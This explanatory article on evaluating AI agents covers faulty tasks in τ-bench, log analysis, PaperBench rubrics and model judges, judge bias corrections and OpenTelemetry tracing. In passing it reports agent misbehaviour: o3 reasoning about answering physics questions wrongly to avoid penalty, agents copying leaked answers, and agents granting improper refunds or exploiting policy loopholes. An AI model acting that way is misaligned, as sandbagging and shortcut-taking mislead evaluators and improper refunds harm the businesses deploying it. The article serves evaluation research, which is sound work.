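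Evaluators can also check the customer in every trial. In *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* (2025), a model judge reads each conversation to confirm that the customer gave the agent all the information it needed.

Talking to a customer is a large part of the difficulty. In one telecom experiment, Barres and colleagues gave the agent a written summary of the problem and control of the customer's tools. When the agent had to guide a simulated customer instead, the success rate fell by 18 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and 25 points for o4-mini.

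Sierra announced the current version, τ³-bench, in March 2026 (*τ³-Bench*). It corrects many of the older tasks, using audits by Amazon and others, and adds voice conversations and a banking domain. Harbor's *sierra-research/tau3-bench* (2026) packages 375 of its tasks. The airline domain is now fairly easy for the best models. Sierra reports that they routinely pass more than 80% of trials in airline, retail and telecom, and Keren, Calderon and colleagues (2026) describe τ²-bench as increasingly saturated. The banking tasks were much harder when they came out. GPT-5.2, the best model at the time, passed 25.5% of trials and had a pass^4 of 9.3%.

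### Why the original scores were too low

In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, presented at ICML 2026, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues re-examined the original airline tasks to see what the scores had missed. They used transcripts from 13 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, all running in a simple scaffold from Sierra.

The researchers began with tasks that agents solved less than 5% of the time and tasks on which the more capable agents did relatively badly. If better agents fail more often, the grader may be penalising correct behaviour. After reading transcripts from these tasks, the researchers wrote a rubric for distinguishing faulty tasks from agent mistakes. Two model judges, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, applied it to failed trials in Docent, a tool for searching transcripts. A judge could mark a task as faulty only if the agent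 had followed the policy and done what the customer reasonably wanted, and an error in the test best explained the failure. The researchers then checked each task by hand.

They concluded that 25 of the 50 tasks were faulty:

| Fault | Tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The expected answer contradicts the policy | 9 | The agent is supposed to cancel a flight that the policy says it can't cancel |
| The customer's instructions are ambiguous | 8 | The customer wants to cancel a reservation, but the instructions don't say which |
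| The database, a tool or the grader has an error | 8 | The tool for upgrading a cabin changes only the price |

In three of the ambiguous tasks, the simulated customer did not act as intended. In one it booked a new flight, in another it confused the direction of a flight, and in the third it cancelled a reservation instead of asking for a compensation certificate.

The nine contradictions are especially bad in a test of rule-following, because an agent can pass those tasks only by breaking the rules. The best score for the original tasks on *TAU-bench Airline*, a Princeton University leaderboard, is 56%, or 28 of the 50 tasks. Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, original)* lists 24 tasks as faulty, which leaves 26, so at least two of the 28 passes seem to have come from faulty tasks.

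Kirgis and colleagues removed the 25 faulty tasks instead of repairing them. The average pass^5 across the 13 models then rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. If 40.0% is correct, the original average was 48% too low, which is where their "nearly 50%" comes from.

The two averages imply that pass^5 on the removed tasks was 1.6% (2 × 20.8 − 40.0), which is strong evidence that something about these tasks was stopping the agents. But removing the hardest tasks from any test raises the average, and the researchers started their search with tasks that agents rarely solved. The result therefore depends on whether the 25 tasks were faulty.

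A separate audit suggests that most of the 25 tasks flagged by Kirgis and colleagues were faulty. In *SABER*, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) flagged 24 tasks, including 20 of those 25. The two teams agreed on whether to flag 41 of the 50 tasks, while chance would predict agreement on 25. Kirgis and colleagues learned of the other audit only after finishing their own.

The 40% figure is less certain as a score for a repaired version of the test, because it assumes that the 25 faulty tasks would be about as hard as the others once fixed. The average for all 50 tasks would be 20% if no agent could solve the repaired ones reliably, and 70% if every agent always solved them. The high scores on Sierra's corrected tasks suggest that the repaired tasks are not unusually hard, although the models have also improved.

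### Agents that give in to customers

Even a corrected pass rate doesn't show how an agent fails. In 13 of the 25 sound tasks, the customer pushes for something the policy forbids. Kirgis and colleagues used a model judge to count how often each agent gave in and granted an improper credit, refund or upgrade. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had about the same pass^5, but GPT-4 Turbo gave in roughly four times as often.

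This difference would matter a lot to an airline. Real customers will soon learn that an agent can be talked into refunds, whereas an agent that wrongly refuses a request may only have to transfer the customer to a person. But the evidence comes from just 13 tasks, and Kirgis and colleagues report accuracy only for the judges used to find faulty tasks, not for the judge used to count cases of persuasion.

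The original grader gives these trials 0 because an improper refund changes the database, but every other failure also gets 0, so the score doesn't distinguish them. Cuadron and colleagues found that mistakes in the steps that change the database are particularly harmful. On the airline tasks, each additional one cut the odds of success by up to 92%, which would reduce an even chance of success to about 7%. The effect is partly due to the grading method, which is based mainly on the database.

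### From a score to a claim about the real world

Kirgis and colleagues draw a broader conclusion from cases like these. They argue that outcomes alone can't support claims about what an agent can do, how useful it will be or whether it is safe. Evaluators also need *log analysis*, the systematic study of transcripts together with the agent's instructions and the grading. The paper sorts the problems into three kinds of threat:

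| Threat | What may not follow | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Internal validity | A high score means high ability, and a low score low ability | Agents find the answers to hacking challenges in online blogs |
| External validity | An able agent will be useful in real work | Pop-ups and CAPTCHAs stop web agents however good they are at other steps |
| Safety | An able agent is safe to deploy | Agents refund or charge customers more than twice the correct amount |

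Threats to internal validity can make scores too high or too low. Some agents solved tasks on SWE-bench, a test of fixing bugs in real software, by looking up later versions of the code. Princeton removed one scaffold's results from its airline leaderboard because the examples in the scaffold's prompt included tasks from the test. But researchers at Transluce, the lab that makes Docent, raised scores on a cybersecurity test by 10% just by installing missing Python packages. UK AISI found that it had underestimated models on another cybersecurity test because some of them refused the tasks. A model may also fail on purpose. In one transcript, OpenAI's o3 reasoned that it should answer physics questions incorrectly because it would be penalised for doing too well.

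A test's external validity depends partly on the resources it gives the agent. Kirgis and colleagues cite one study of cyberattacks in which performance kept improving as agents used more tokens, up to 50 million. A test with a much lower token limit could therefore underestimate what an attacker with a large budget could do.

The safety examples are the strongest argument for reading transcripts, because a correct result can completely hide a problem. In a study of web agents, nearly 40% of successful runs broke a policy. In another case, o3 considered underperforming on a test but then answered honestly. A grader that checks only the answer can't distinguish this run from one in which o3 never considered underperforming.

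### Faults in other graders

τ²-bench also marked down an agent for finding a better solution. Anthropic describes a flight-booking task in which Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy that got the customer a better result than the expected one. The test counted this as a failure. Anthropic sees it as an example of a model outgrowing a fixed test, but an airline might not want its agent to look for loopholes in its own policy. The transcript shows what the agent did, and someone still has to decide whether it was acceptable.

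Some of the tasks METR uses to measure how long a job AI can complete had a clearer fault. The instructions told the agent to reach a certain score, but the grader required it to exceed that score. Models such as Claude lost marks for following the instructions, while models that ignored the stated goal did better. Kirgis and colleagues also report a scoring bug in HCAST, a set of METR tasks, which led to a 16% underestimate of Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance.

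The grader that rejected 96.12 accounts for only part of the rise in Claude Opus 4.5's CORE-Bench score from 42% to 95%. Kirgis and colleagues attribute an underestimate of 17% to overly strict numerical grading, which explains at most 17 of the 53 percentage points. The rest must have come from the new scaffold and from repairs to other faults, such as ambiguous tasks and results that no agent could reproduce exactly. How much each change contributed can't be determined from the two scores.

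SWE-bench has the opposite problem, since its graders accept work that people would reject. An agent passes if its change to the code, called a patch, fixes the failing tests without breaking others. According to a March 2026 METR study cited by Kirgis and colleagues, the software's maintainers would not have merged about half of the passing patches. Many of the objections concerned code quality, readability or the project's standards, which the tests don't measure.

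This matters more as scores rise. Anthropic reported in January 2026 that models had gone from 40% to more than 80% within a year on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used version of the test. If maintainers would reject half the passing patches at that level too, an agent that scores 80% would produce an acceptable patch for about 40% of tasks. Anthropic also warns that the test is close to saturation. Large improvements in ability now appear as small gains in the score, because only the hardest tasks are left.

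### Objections to log analysis

One objection is that evaluators wouldn't need to read transcripts if they built tests with correct tasks and graders. Kirgis and colleagues reply that nobody can predict every shortcut a capable agent might find. This is convincing for shortcuts, but less so for their own airline results. A program could have found some of the errors there before any agent ran, such as reservations with dates in the past, and the generator for the telecom tasks already performs checks of this kind. However, these checks can't stop the simulated customer from making mistakes during a conversation, and such mistakes still affected 16% of the telecom conversations. Reading transcripts is also one of the main ways to improve tests, as the airline audits show.

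Others argue that a company may not care how an agent solved a problem as long as it did, and that separate tests could look for dangerous or costly behaviour. Kirgis and colleagues answer that a test is meant to predict how an agent will behave elsewhere, and that a success that depends on a leaked answer or a quirk of the scaffold won't be repeated there.

The persuasion results partly support this objection. Sierra could publish a separate score for the tasks with pushy customers, which would probably show much of the difference between GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash without anyone reading a transcript. But this works only for behaviour that somebody thought to test and that changes the outcome. It wouldn't reveal an agent that skips a required confirmation and then makes the correct booking, unless the test also checks the conversation.

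The most practical objection to log analysis is that it relies on model judges, which make mistakes and cost money. Kirgis and colleagues think that looking for one behaviour in a finished transcript is much easier than completing the task. It is often cheaper too. In the earlier token-limit example, the agent used about as many tokens to produce the 32,000-token conversation as a judge would use to read it 16 times.

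Their judges were good at finding faulty tasks but raised many false alarms. The researchers' own labels give these results:

| Judge | Tasks flagged | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35 | 66% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33 | 73% | 96% |

These figures could overstate the judges' accuracy, because the researchers had seen the judges' flags before they checked the tasks by hand. The audit by Cuadron and colleagues provides a fairer comparison, with similar results. GPT-5 flagged 22 of the 24 tasks on their list with 63% precision, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged all 24 with 73% precision.

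Judges with this error profile are useful for deciding which tasks a person should check, but they are not reliable enough to remove tasks on their own. If Kirgis and colleagues had accepted all of GPT-5's flags, they would have removed 12 sound tasks and kept two faulty ones, leaving only 15 tasks in the test.

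## PaperBench: scoring long work with a rubric and a model judge

PaperBench, which OpenAI released in April 2025, tests whether an agent can read a machine learning paper and replicate its results from scratch. Two people who replicate the same paper will write different programs, and each may complete only part of the work, so a grader can't compare their work with a single correct answer, such as the one final database each airline task was meant to have. OpenAI therefore wrote a detailed rubric for every paper and used a model judge to apply it.

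### From a paper to a folder of code

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) uses 20 papers from ICML 2024, a leading machine learning conference. The agent receives a paper and an addendum in which one of the paper's authors fills gaps. The agent can browse the web but can't use the authors' code or anyone else's replication. A simple program searched the agents' logs for forbidden web addresses, and people reviewed the matches. Ten of the 646 runs broke this rule and received a score of zero.

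The agent has to submit a folder of code with a script called `reproduce.sh`. When its time is up, the evaluators copy the folder to a fresh machine and run the script there, so they can distinguish results the code produces from numbers the agent typed into a file. The agent never sees the rubric and has to work out from the paper what to replicate.

### The tree of criteria

Each rubric is a tree. At the top is the statement that the agent has replicated the paper. Below it are the main parts of the job, which split into smaller and smaller parts. The criteria at the ends of the branches, called leaves, are the only ones that the judge grades, and it can only pass or fail them. The 20 rubrics have 8,316 leaves of three types:

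| Type of leaf | Question for the judge | Main evidence | Leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code Development | Does the code correctly implement this part? | source code | 3,674 |
| Execution | Did this step run? | source code and the script's log | 4,076 |
| Result Match | Do the results agree with the paper? | the log and output files | 566 |

Every criterion has a weight that reflects its importance relative to its siblings, the other criteria under the same parent. A parent's score is the weighted average of its children's scores, and the calculation moves up the tree until it reaches the top. Here is a small invented example:

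| Part (weight) | Leaf (weight) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Method implemented (3) | Encoder written (2) | pass |
| | Training loop written (1) | pass |
| | Evaluation written (1) | fail |
| Experiments run (1) | Main experiment ran (1) | pass |
| | Comparison ran (1) | fail |
| Results match (2) | New method beats the old one (1) | fail |

- Method implemented: (2 × 1 + 1 × 1 + 1 × 0) / 4 = 0.75
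- Experiments run: (1 × 1 + 1 × 0) / 2 = 0.50
- Results match: 0
- Whole paper: (3 × 0.75 + 1 × 0.50 + 2 × 0) / 6 = 0.46

The replication score is 46%. A leaf's effect on the score depends on every weight above it. The encoder leaf has half the weight within its part, and that part has half the weight in the whole tree, so the leaf can contribute 25 percentage points.

The benchmark's final score is the unweighted average of the scores on its 20 papers. One paper's rubric has 1,963 leaves and another's has 69, so a typical leaf in the shorter rubric moves the final score about 28 times as much.

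### Making a criterion checkable

Writing the rubrics was the slowest part of the project and took weeks per paper. Two engineers drafted each paper's rubric, colleagues reviewed it, and one of that paper's authors corrected it, often over several rounds. The team kept splitting criteria until an expert who knew the paper could check each leaf in less than 15 minutes. They also asked models such as o1 to write rubrics, but the models could not produce reliable ones from start to finish.

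Splitting a broad criterion into narrower ones makes it easier to grade. In one rubric, a criterion near the top of a branch requires a working "encoder network", which leaves the grader to decide what counts. A leaf below it requires the encoder to rescale the reward to between 0 and 1, multiply by 32 and round down, which is meant to sort rewards into 32 bins. A grader can look for those operations in the code. The wording still has a small gap, because a reward that rescales to exactly 1 gives the number 32 and so creates a 33rd bin.

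The same approach works for the refund agent. "The agent explains the refund clearly" is vague, since one grader may want a date and another may care about tone. A checkable version is:

> The agent's last message states the refund amount, the card or account that will receive it, and when the money should arrive. All three match the refund tool's output. The agent fails this item if any of them is missing or wrong.

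Two graders should now agree on almost every transcript, and an evaluator who wants to know which detail is missing can split the criterion into three leaves. But the new criterion is narrower than the old one. An agent could pass by putting all three facts into a confusing paragraph, so the evaluator may still want a separate criterion for readability, though graders will probably disagree about it more often.

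Having the judge grade every leaf separately is expensive because there are hundreds of them. Starace and colleagues tried merging all criteria below the third level of the tree and having the judge score each merged group from 0 to 1. On one submission, this cut the cost of grading to a tenth and barely changed the score, but it worked badly in some other cases.

### Comparing the judge with people

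An expert needs tens of hours to grade one submission. The model judge, SimpleJudge, grades each leaf separately, using the paper, the criterion and the relevant files. If the submission is too long, the model first ranks the files by relevance and reads only the top ten.

To measure the judge's accuracy, the team collected partial replications of five papers, had people grade every leaf, and compared the judge's verdicts with theirs. The F1 scores below are averages over the papers:

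| Judge | F1 | Cost per submission |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.49 | $0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.59 | $8 |
| GPT-4o | 0.73 | $120 |
| o3-mini | 0.83 | $66 |
| o1 | 0.84 | $830 |

OpenAI chose o3-mini as the judge. It was nearly as accurate as o1 and cost less than a tenth as much. A person grading for 12 hours at $100 an hour would cost $1,200.

The o3-mini judge's accuracy varied by type of leaf, which the overall figure doesn't show. Its F1 was 0.94 on Result Match, 0.82 on Execution and only 0.72 on Code Development. Comparing two numbers is easier than deciding whether unfamiliar code is correct. The agents of 2025 earned most of their credit on Code Development, so their scores depended mainly on the verdicts the judge was most likely to get wrong. The evaluation of the judge also didn't include submissions designed to fool it.

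### From 21% to 93%

In the main experiment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 21.0% and o1 scored 13.2%. Most of the other agents stopped early, often treating the task as finished. When the team changed the scaffold to remove the option to stop and prompt the models to work step by step, o1 rose to 24.4% and Claude fell to 16.1%, reversing their order.

Eight people who had or were pursuing a PhD in machine learning tried to replicate some of the same papers. On three of those papers, the best of three human attempts averaged 41.4% after 48 hours of work, compared with 26.6% for o1.

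Models have since passed that level by a wide margin. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max scored 93% in August 2026, according to the AI news site The Decoder (*Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3.8-Max*, 2026). In Alibaba's comparison, reproduced in noze's *Qwen3.8-Max*, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 90.5% and Claude Fable 5 scored 88.8%.

The judge's accuracy matters more when scores are this high. The o3-mini judge had an average recall of 0.83. If it accepted only 83% of correct leaves, even a perfect replication would score only about 83%. A score of 93% therefore suggests a judge that is more accurate than the 2025 judge, or more lenient. At scores this high, a gap of two or three points between models is also hard to interpret.

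Alibaba also gave its model a paper that is not in PaperBench. Over five days, the model wrote 7,600 lines of code, ran 33 training jobs and reproduced all six of the paper's main results. It then tested 18 ideas of its own and beat the paper's method by 2.7 points on a mathematics test. A result like this needs less judging because anyone can compare the numbers.

Many researchers use a cheaper version called PaperBench Code-Dev, which grades only the code and never runs it. *PaperBench* reports that one 12-hour attempt by o1 costs about $400, before grading. Code-Dev needs no graphics processor and cuts the cost of grading from $66 to $10. *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025) used a small subset of Code-Dev for this reason. But Code-Dev scores correlate only weakly with scores on the full test (r = 0.48 for o1). They are also much higher, with o1 scoring 43.4% on Code-Dev and 24.4%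 on the full test using the same scaffold.

### What partial credit can hide

Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 21.0% mostly by writing plausible code, but it replicated almost nothing. It earned 35.4% of the credit on leaves for code, 1.8% on those for execution and 0.7% on those for matching results. The best human attempts earned 72.4%, 20.4% and 8.9%, respectively.

Partial credit was still useful because, with a rubric that contained only results, nearly every agent would have scored close to zero. OpenAI could not then have distinguished a model that wrote half the method from one that wrote none. Partial credit also helps when a half-finished job has some value, or when a developer wants to know which part to fix.

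A rubric score is misleading when one failure makes the rest of the work worthless. Suppose a rubric for the refund agent gives 20 points for checking the customer's identity, 20 for finding the order, 40 for paying the correct refund and 20 for explaining it. One agent pays the wrong person but does everything else right. Another pays the right person but skips the identity check and explains nothing. Both score 60%, although a company would not consider the two results equal.

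The usual remedy is a gate, a criterion that sets the whole score to zero if the agent fails it. τ-bench does this by multiplying its checks together. PaperBench's gate covers only execution and results, so a submission without a `reproduce.sh` script gets no credit for those but keeps its credit for code. Starace and colleagues suggest also recording which criteria depend on which others. Evaluators who keep a plain average should at least publish the score for each type of leaf.

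### Single scores, negative points and comparisons

Some evaluators skip the list of criteria and ask the judge for one overall score from 1 to 5. This is quick to set up, but a 3 could mean a mediocre answer or an excellent one with a serious mistake. Judges may also be less consistent on such scales. In *Judge Reliability Harness*, a study from the research organisation RAND, Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) tested four judges on several benchmarks. The judges matched the expected grade 37% to 53% of the time on student essays scored from 1 to 6, and 60% to 79% of the time on two tests with yes-or-no verdicts.

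Part of that gap exists because guessing is right one time in six on the essays and one time in two on the others. The judges' mistakes on the essays were also often small. They were off by an average of 0.23 to 0.48 points on essays generated to represent each grade. A 1-to-6 score can therefore be good enough for ranking but a poor basis for a fixed pass mark.

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025 to test answers to health questions, uses separate criteria with negative points. Doctors wrote criteria for each conversation and gave each criterion a value between −10 and 10. The score is the sum of the points for the criteria that the answer meets, divided by the total of the positive points. A refund rubric might give 5 points for the correct refund, 3 for the explanation and 2 for courtesy, and take away 8 for paying the wrong person. An agent that explains the refund politely but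 pays the wrong person gets (3 + 2 − 8) / 10, or −30%. Negative points can express how bad a mistake is, which a gate can't do. But the penalty has to be large enough, because with a penalty of only 2 points the same agent would score 30%.

In a pairwise comparison, the judge sees two answers to the same request and picks the better one. This suits qualities that are hard to define, such as good writing, because the judge doesn't need a scale. The result is a win rate against another agent, which doesn't show whether either agent is good enough, since one of them wins even if both pay the wrong person. Judges can also be inconsistent, preferring A to B, B to C and C to A.

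### What can sway a judge

Users of a model judge need to know how accurate it is and what can distort its scores. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) divides a judge's reliability into four parts: accuracy, resistance to bias, whether several judges make independent errors, and whether someone can audit how the judge reached its verdict. Independence matters because a panel of judges that all make the same errors is no better than one of them. In the RAND study, the best panel of three had the same accuracy on agent transcripts as the best single judge.

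In pairwise comparisons, the order of the answers can change the judge's verdict. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) reviews earlier studies which found that this was enough to change how models ranked. Evaluators can run each comparison in both orders and count it as a tie if the verdict changes. A judge that grades one answer at a time against a rubric avoids this particular problem.

**Length.** Judges often prefer longer answers, but longer answers may also be better. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, a paper from UK AISI, offer a way to separate such effects. Their method fits a regression to scores from people and judges. An equation that combines several of their examples is:

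latent score = β₀ + β₁ · grader + β₂ · model + β₃ · (grader × model) + β₄ · length

The latent score is continuous, and the method divides it into grades, for example from 1 to 10. β₁ shows whether the judge is stricter or more lenient than people, and β₂ shows which model gives better answers. β₃ shows whether the judge favours a particular model more than people do, and β₄ shows the effect of length. An evaluator could add a grader × length term to test whether the judge favours long answers more than people do. Because the method is Bayesian, it gives a range of plausible values for each effect, which helps when there are few human scores.

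Dubois and colleagues demonstrate the method on simulated data, so their paper shows how to look for bias but not how biased real judges are.

RAND's harness takes a more direct approach by changing an answer and checking whether the grade changes with it. Some edits should make no difference, such as extra blank lines, a paraphrase or a longer version with the same content. Others reverse the correct verdict. This table shows how often the four judges, on average, gave the expected grade:

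| Change to the answer | HarmBench (yes/no) | FORTRESS (yes/no) | PERSUADE (1 to 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (exact copies) | 68% | 83% | 38% |
| Layout only (three tests) | 50–62% | 73–83% | 35–53% |
| Paraphrase | 72% | 58% | 60% |
| Longer version | 77% | 65% | 43% |

Dev and colleagues conclude that layout affects judges more than wording does. On the PERSUADE essays, the judges did no better on exact copies than on longer versions, so many of these errors have nothing to do with length. Only FORTRESS shows a clear drop for longer answers. Most of the tests used just ten items, so a single item changes a judge's result by ten points.

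The harness can also edit agent transcripts from Inspect logs. In this test, the judges read 16 transcripts with a planted violation and 16 that the harness had edited to meet the rubric. Claude Opus 4.5 missed five violations. Gemini 2.5 Pro missed two but wrongly failed four of the good transcripts. GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick did best, with two misses and one false alarm each, and Llama was by far the cheapest judge. But with only 16 violations to detect, the 95% interval for Claude's detection rate runs from 44% to 86%, and GPT-4o's from 64% to 97%, so the ranking could easily change in a larger test.

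**Self-preference.** A judge may favour answers from its own model or model family. This bias is hard to measure because a strong model's answers may really be better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) therefore separates legitimate self-preference from the harmful kind. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compares the scores a judge gives its own answers with the scores three other models give them, and finds that answer style and the judge's training data influence the bias. Those reference judges are also language models and may have their own biases.

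More recent evidence is mixed. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) removed stylistic clues and found no significant self-preference after accounting for answer quality and each judge's strictness. But telling a judge that an answer was its own, or another model's, did bias its scores, so evaluators should remove model names from transcripts before grading. *Who Judges Matters* cites a 2026 study that found judges favored models from their own family even when grading with rubrics, so a detailed rubric doesn't guarantee neutrality.

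Ai2's *AstaBench update spring 2026* (2026) gives results for AstaBench, a broader test of research agents. Claude Opus 4.7 leads in End-to-End Discovery, where a Claude model is the judge, and GPT-5.5 leads in three other categories. Claude may well deserve its lead, but a second judge from another company would make the result more convincing. In PaperBench's main experiment in 2025, by contrast, an OpenAI judge gave the highest score to a Claude model.

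### High agreement can mean little

A judge's rate of agreement with people, which evaluators often report, can be high even if the judge ignores the work it is grading. In 2025, agents failed nearly every Result Match leaf in PaperBench, so a judge that always answered "fail" would have been right on nearly all of them.

*Cohen's kappa* adjusts for this by subtracting the agreement that two graders would reach by chance:

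kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Suppose a person and a judge each grade 100 refund trials:

| | Person: pass | Person: fail |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: pass | 90 | 4 |
| Judge: fail | 5 | 1 |

The person and the judge agree on 91 of the 100 trials. The person passes 95% and the judge passes 94%, so by chance both would pass 0.95 × 0.94 = 89.3% of trials and both would fail 0.05 × 0.06 = 0.3%. Chance agreement is 89.6%, so kappa is (0.91 − 0.896) / (1 − 0.896), or 0.13. The judge found only one of the five failed refunds. A judge that passed every trial would agree with the person on 95 trials, but its kappa would be 0.

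Kappa also depends on how common failures are. A judge that correctly labels 90% of good trials and 90% of bad ones has a kappa of 0.80 if half the trials are bad, but only 0.43 if 5% are, so comparing kappas from different tests is risky. Recall and specificity don't change with the failure rate, as long as the trials in both tests are equally easy for the judge to grade.

### Correcting a pass rate

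The correction given earlier for a scanner's flags also works for pass rates. Here recall is the share of successful trials that the judge passes, and specificity is the share of failed trials that it fails. The judge's passes include most of the successes and some of the failures:

observed rate = true rate × recall + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

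Suppose the judge passes 70% of trials, with a recall of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.70. The estimated true pass rate is (0.70 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.40 / 0.65, or about 62%, so the judge's errors inflated the agent's score by about eight points. They would also make progress look slower, because a true improvement of 10 points raises the observed rate by only 6.5.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that a judge overrates weak agents and underrates strong ones. For the judge in this example, the two kinds of mistake cancel out when the true rate is 86%.

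Evaluators have to estimate recall and specificity from trials that people have labelled, which adds uncertainty. If the judge grades 1,000 trials and people label 100 successes and 100 failures, the interval that Lee and colleagues recommend runs from 53% to 70%. An evaluator who ignored the judge's errors would report 67% to 73%, which doesn't include the corrected estimate. Having the judge grade more trials hardly narrows the interval, because most of the uncertainty comes from the human labels. In this case, labelling more failures would narrow it most.

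The correction fails when the judge's recall and specificity add up to 1, because the judge then passes good and bad trials equally often and the formula divides by zero. When the sum is only slightly above 1, small errors in the estimates change the result a lot. The formula can also give impossible values. If the same judge passed only 25% of trials, the estimate would be −8%, which suggests that the measured error rates probably don't apply to those trials.

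Less obviously, using one set of error rates for two agents can rank them in the wrong order. Suppose a second agent succeeds in only 50% of trials but writes such convincing closing messages that the judge's specificity falls to 0.50. The judge then passes 72.5% of that agent's trials. Correcting this with the first agent's error rates gives 65%, which puts the second agent ahead of the first, at 62%, even though the second is worse.

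Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found such a reversal in real data. Two judges graded two models' answers to biology questions, and both judges were much better at telling right answers from wrong ones for one of the models. For one judge, recall + specificity − 1 was 0.53 on that model and 0.18 on the other. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates led to a confident conclusion that the better model was worse. In Fiedler's simulations, when a judge's accuracy differed enough between the models, the corrected comparison was less accurate than the raw one.

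Evaluators should therefore label some trials from every agent they compare. They can then also use another estimator, PPI++. In its simplest form, it takes the human pass rate on the labelled trials and adds the judge's pass rate on all trials minus its pass rate on the labelled ones. If people pass 60% of an agent's labelled trials, and the judge passes 68% of those and 70% of all trials, the estimate is 60 + (70 − 68) = 62%. When the judge was weak or treated the two models differently, PPI++ performed much better in the simulations.

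## OpenTelemetry: a common format for recording agent runs

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that defines a common way for programs to record what they do and send the records to a monitoring tool. Engineers have long used it for ordinary web services, and it now has standard names for the parts of an agent run, such as a model call or a tool call. Unlike the tasks in τ-bench, live refund requests come without a prepared answer, so the shop has to rely largely on what the software recorded to learn about a run.

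A shared format also lets a company change its monitoring tool without rewriting the code that produces the records. Groves (2026), an engineer at the monitoring company Datadog, adds in the talk *OpenTelemetry GenAI in the wild* that standard records can pass through the sampling and redaction rules a company already uses for its other software.

### How software records a span

The code that produces the records is called instrumentation. It may come with the agent's framework or with a library that wraps the framework, or the developers may write it themselves. For the refund tool, it could look like this in Python:

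```python
with tracer.start_as_current_span(
    "execute_tool issue_refund",
    attributes={
        "gen_ai.operation.name": "execute_tool",
        "gen_ai.tool.name": "issue_refund",
    },
):
    result = issue_refund(order_id="1042", amount=80)
```

1. Just before the tool runs, the code opens a span, which gets a start time, its own ID and the ID of the trace.
2. OpenTelemetry checks which span is already open and saves that span's ID as the parent. Here it is the agent's span.
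3. The code attaches attributes, which are named values such as the name of the tool.
4. When the tool finishes, the span closes and gets an end time. If the tool raised an exception, the span also gets an error status.
5. An exporter sends finished spans in batches to a backend, the program that stores and displays them. Some backends, such as Langfuse, can also score the runs.

The backend uses the parent IDs to arrange the spans into a tree.

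### One refund as a tree

Suppose a customer asks for a refund on order 1042. The model requests two tools in its first reply, the scaffold runs them one after the other, and the model then writes the answer. The trace could look like this, with invented figures:

```
invoke_agent refund_agent         6.2 s
├── chat example-model            2.1 s   1,850 tokens in, 96 out
├── execute_tool look_up_order    0.3 s
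├── execute_tool issue_refund     0.9 s
└── chat example-model            2.7 s   2,240 tokens in, 71 out
```

OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* shows a tree of the same shape for the coding assistant Copilot. In the refund example, the two model calls take 4.8 of the 6.2 seconds, so a faster payment system would barely shorten the customer's wait.

Each span also carries attributes:

| Span | Some of its attributes |
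|---|---|
| `invoke_agent refund_agent` | `gen_ai.agent.name` = refund_agent<br>`gen_ai.agent.version` = 1.4<br>`gen_ai.conversation.id` = conv_881 |
| `chat example-model` (first call) | `gen_ai.request.model` = example-model<br>`gen_ai.usage.input_tokens` = 1850<br>`gen_ai.usage.output_tokens` = 96<br>`gen_ai.response.finish_reasons` = ["tool_calls"] |
| `execute_tool issue_refund` | `gen_ai.tool.name` = issue_refund<br>`gen_ai.tool.call.id` = call_02 |

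### The conventions for generative AI

These names come from OpenTelemetry's semantic conventions, which define what each span and attribute means. *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* requires few attributes. A model call must have an operation name and a provider. Token counts are only recommended, so a trace can follow the convention without them.

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines two kinds of span for agents. `create_agent` records the creation of an agent, usually on a remote service, and `invoke_agent` records each time it runs. The agent's optional version number is useful for regression testing because a team that changes a prompt can compare live runs of version 1.4 with those of version 1.5.

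The `invoke_agent` span may also include token counts, which can cause double counting. The two model calls above used 4,090 input tokens in total. If the agent's span also records that total, a dashboard that adds up input tokens across all spans will show 8,180.

The conventions also cover grading. Version 1.38 introduced an event for evaluation results, `gen_ai.evaluation.result`, according to a history of the conventions by the database company Greptime (2026). An event records a single moment, and this one can hold the name of a criterion, a score, a label and an explanation. A model judge could use it to attach "clear explanation: fail" to the refund agent's last message. Using the standard format does not ensure that the verdict is accurate.

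Version 1.39 extended the conventions to the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to tools. Later versions added spans for document retrieval, as well as counts of cached and reasoning tokens.

### Why traces leave out the messages

By default, the trace of this refund contains no complaint, order number, amount or reply. Under OpenTelemetry's conventions, libraries should not record messages, tool arguments or tool results unless the user opts in. This content is often sensitive and expensive to store, and privacy law may restrict where a company can keep it. A company may also want its engineers to see how long a run took without letting them read customers' messages.

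OpenTelemetry describes three options:

| Option | What the trace contains | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Record no content (default) | names, times, token counts and errors | anywhere |
| Record content on the spans | all of the above and the full messages | test systems, or live systems with modest volumes and storage that meets privacy rules |
| Store content separately | a reference to storage with its own access controls | live systems with large volumes or sensitive data |

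The third option is unfinished because the convention does not yet define a common way to write the reference. As a result, one vendor's tool may be unable to find messages that another vendor's library stored.

The second option can take up a lot of space because each model call's span contains the whole conversation up to that point. As with token limits in Inspect, the total stored grows much faster than the conversation.

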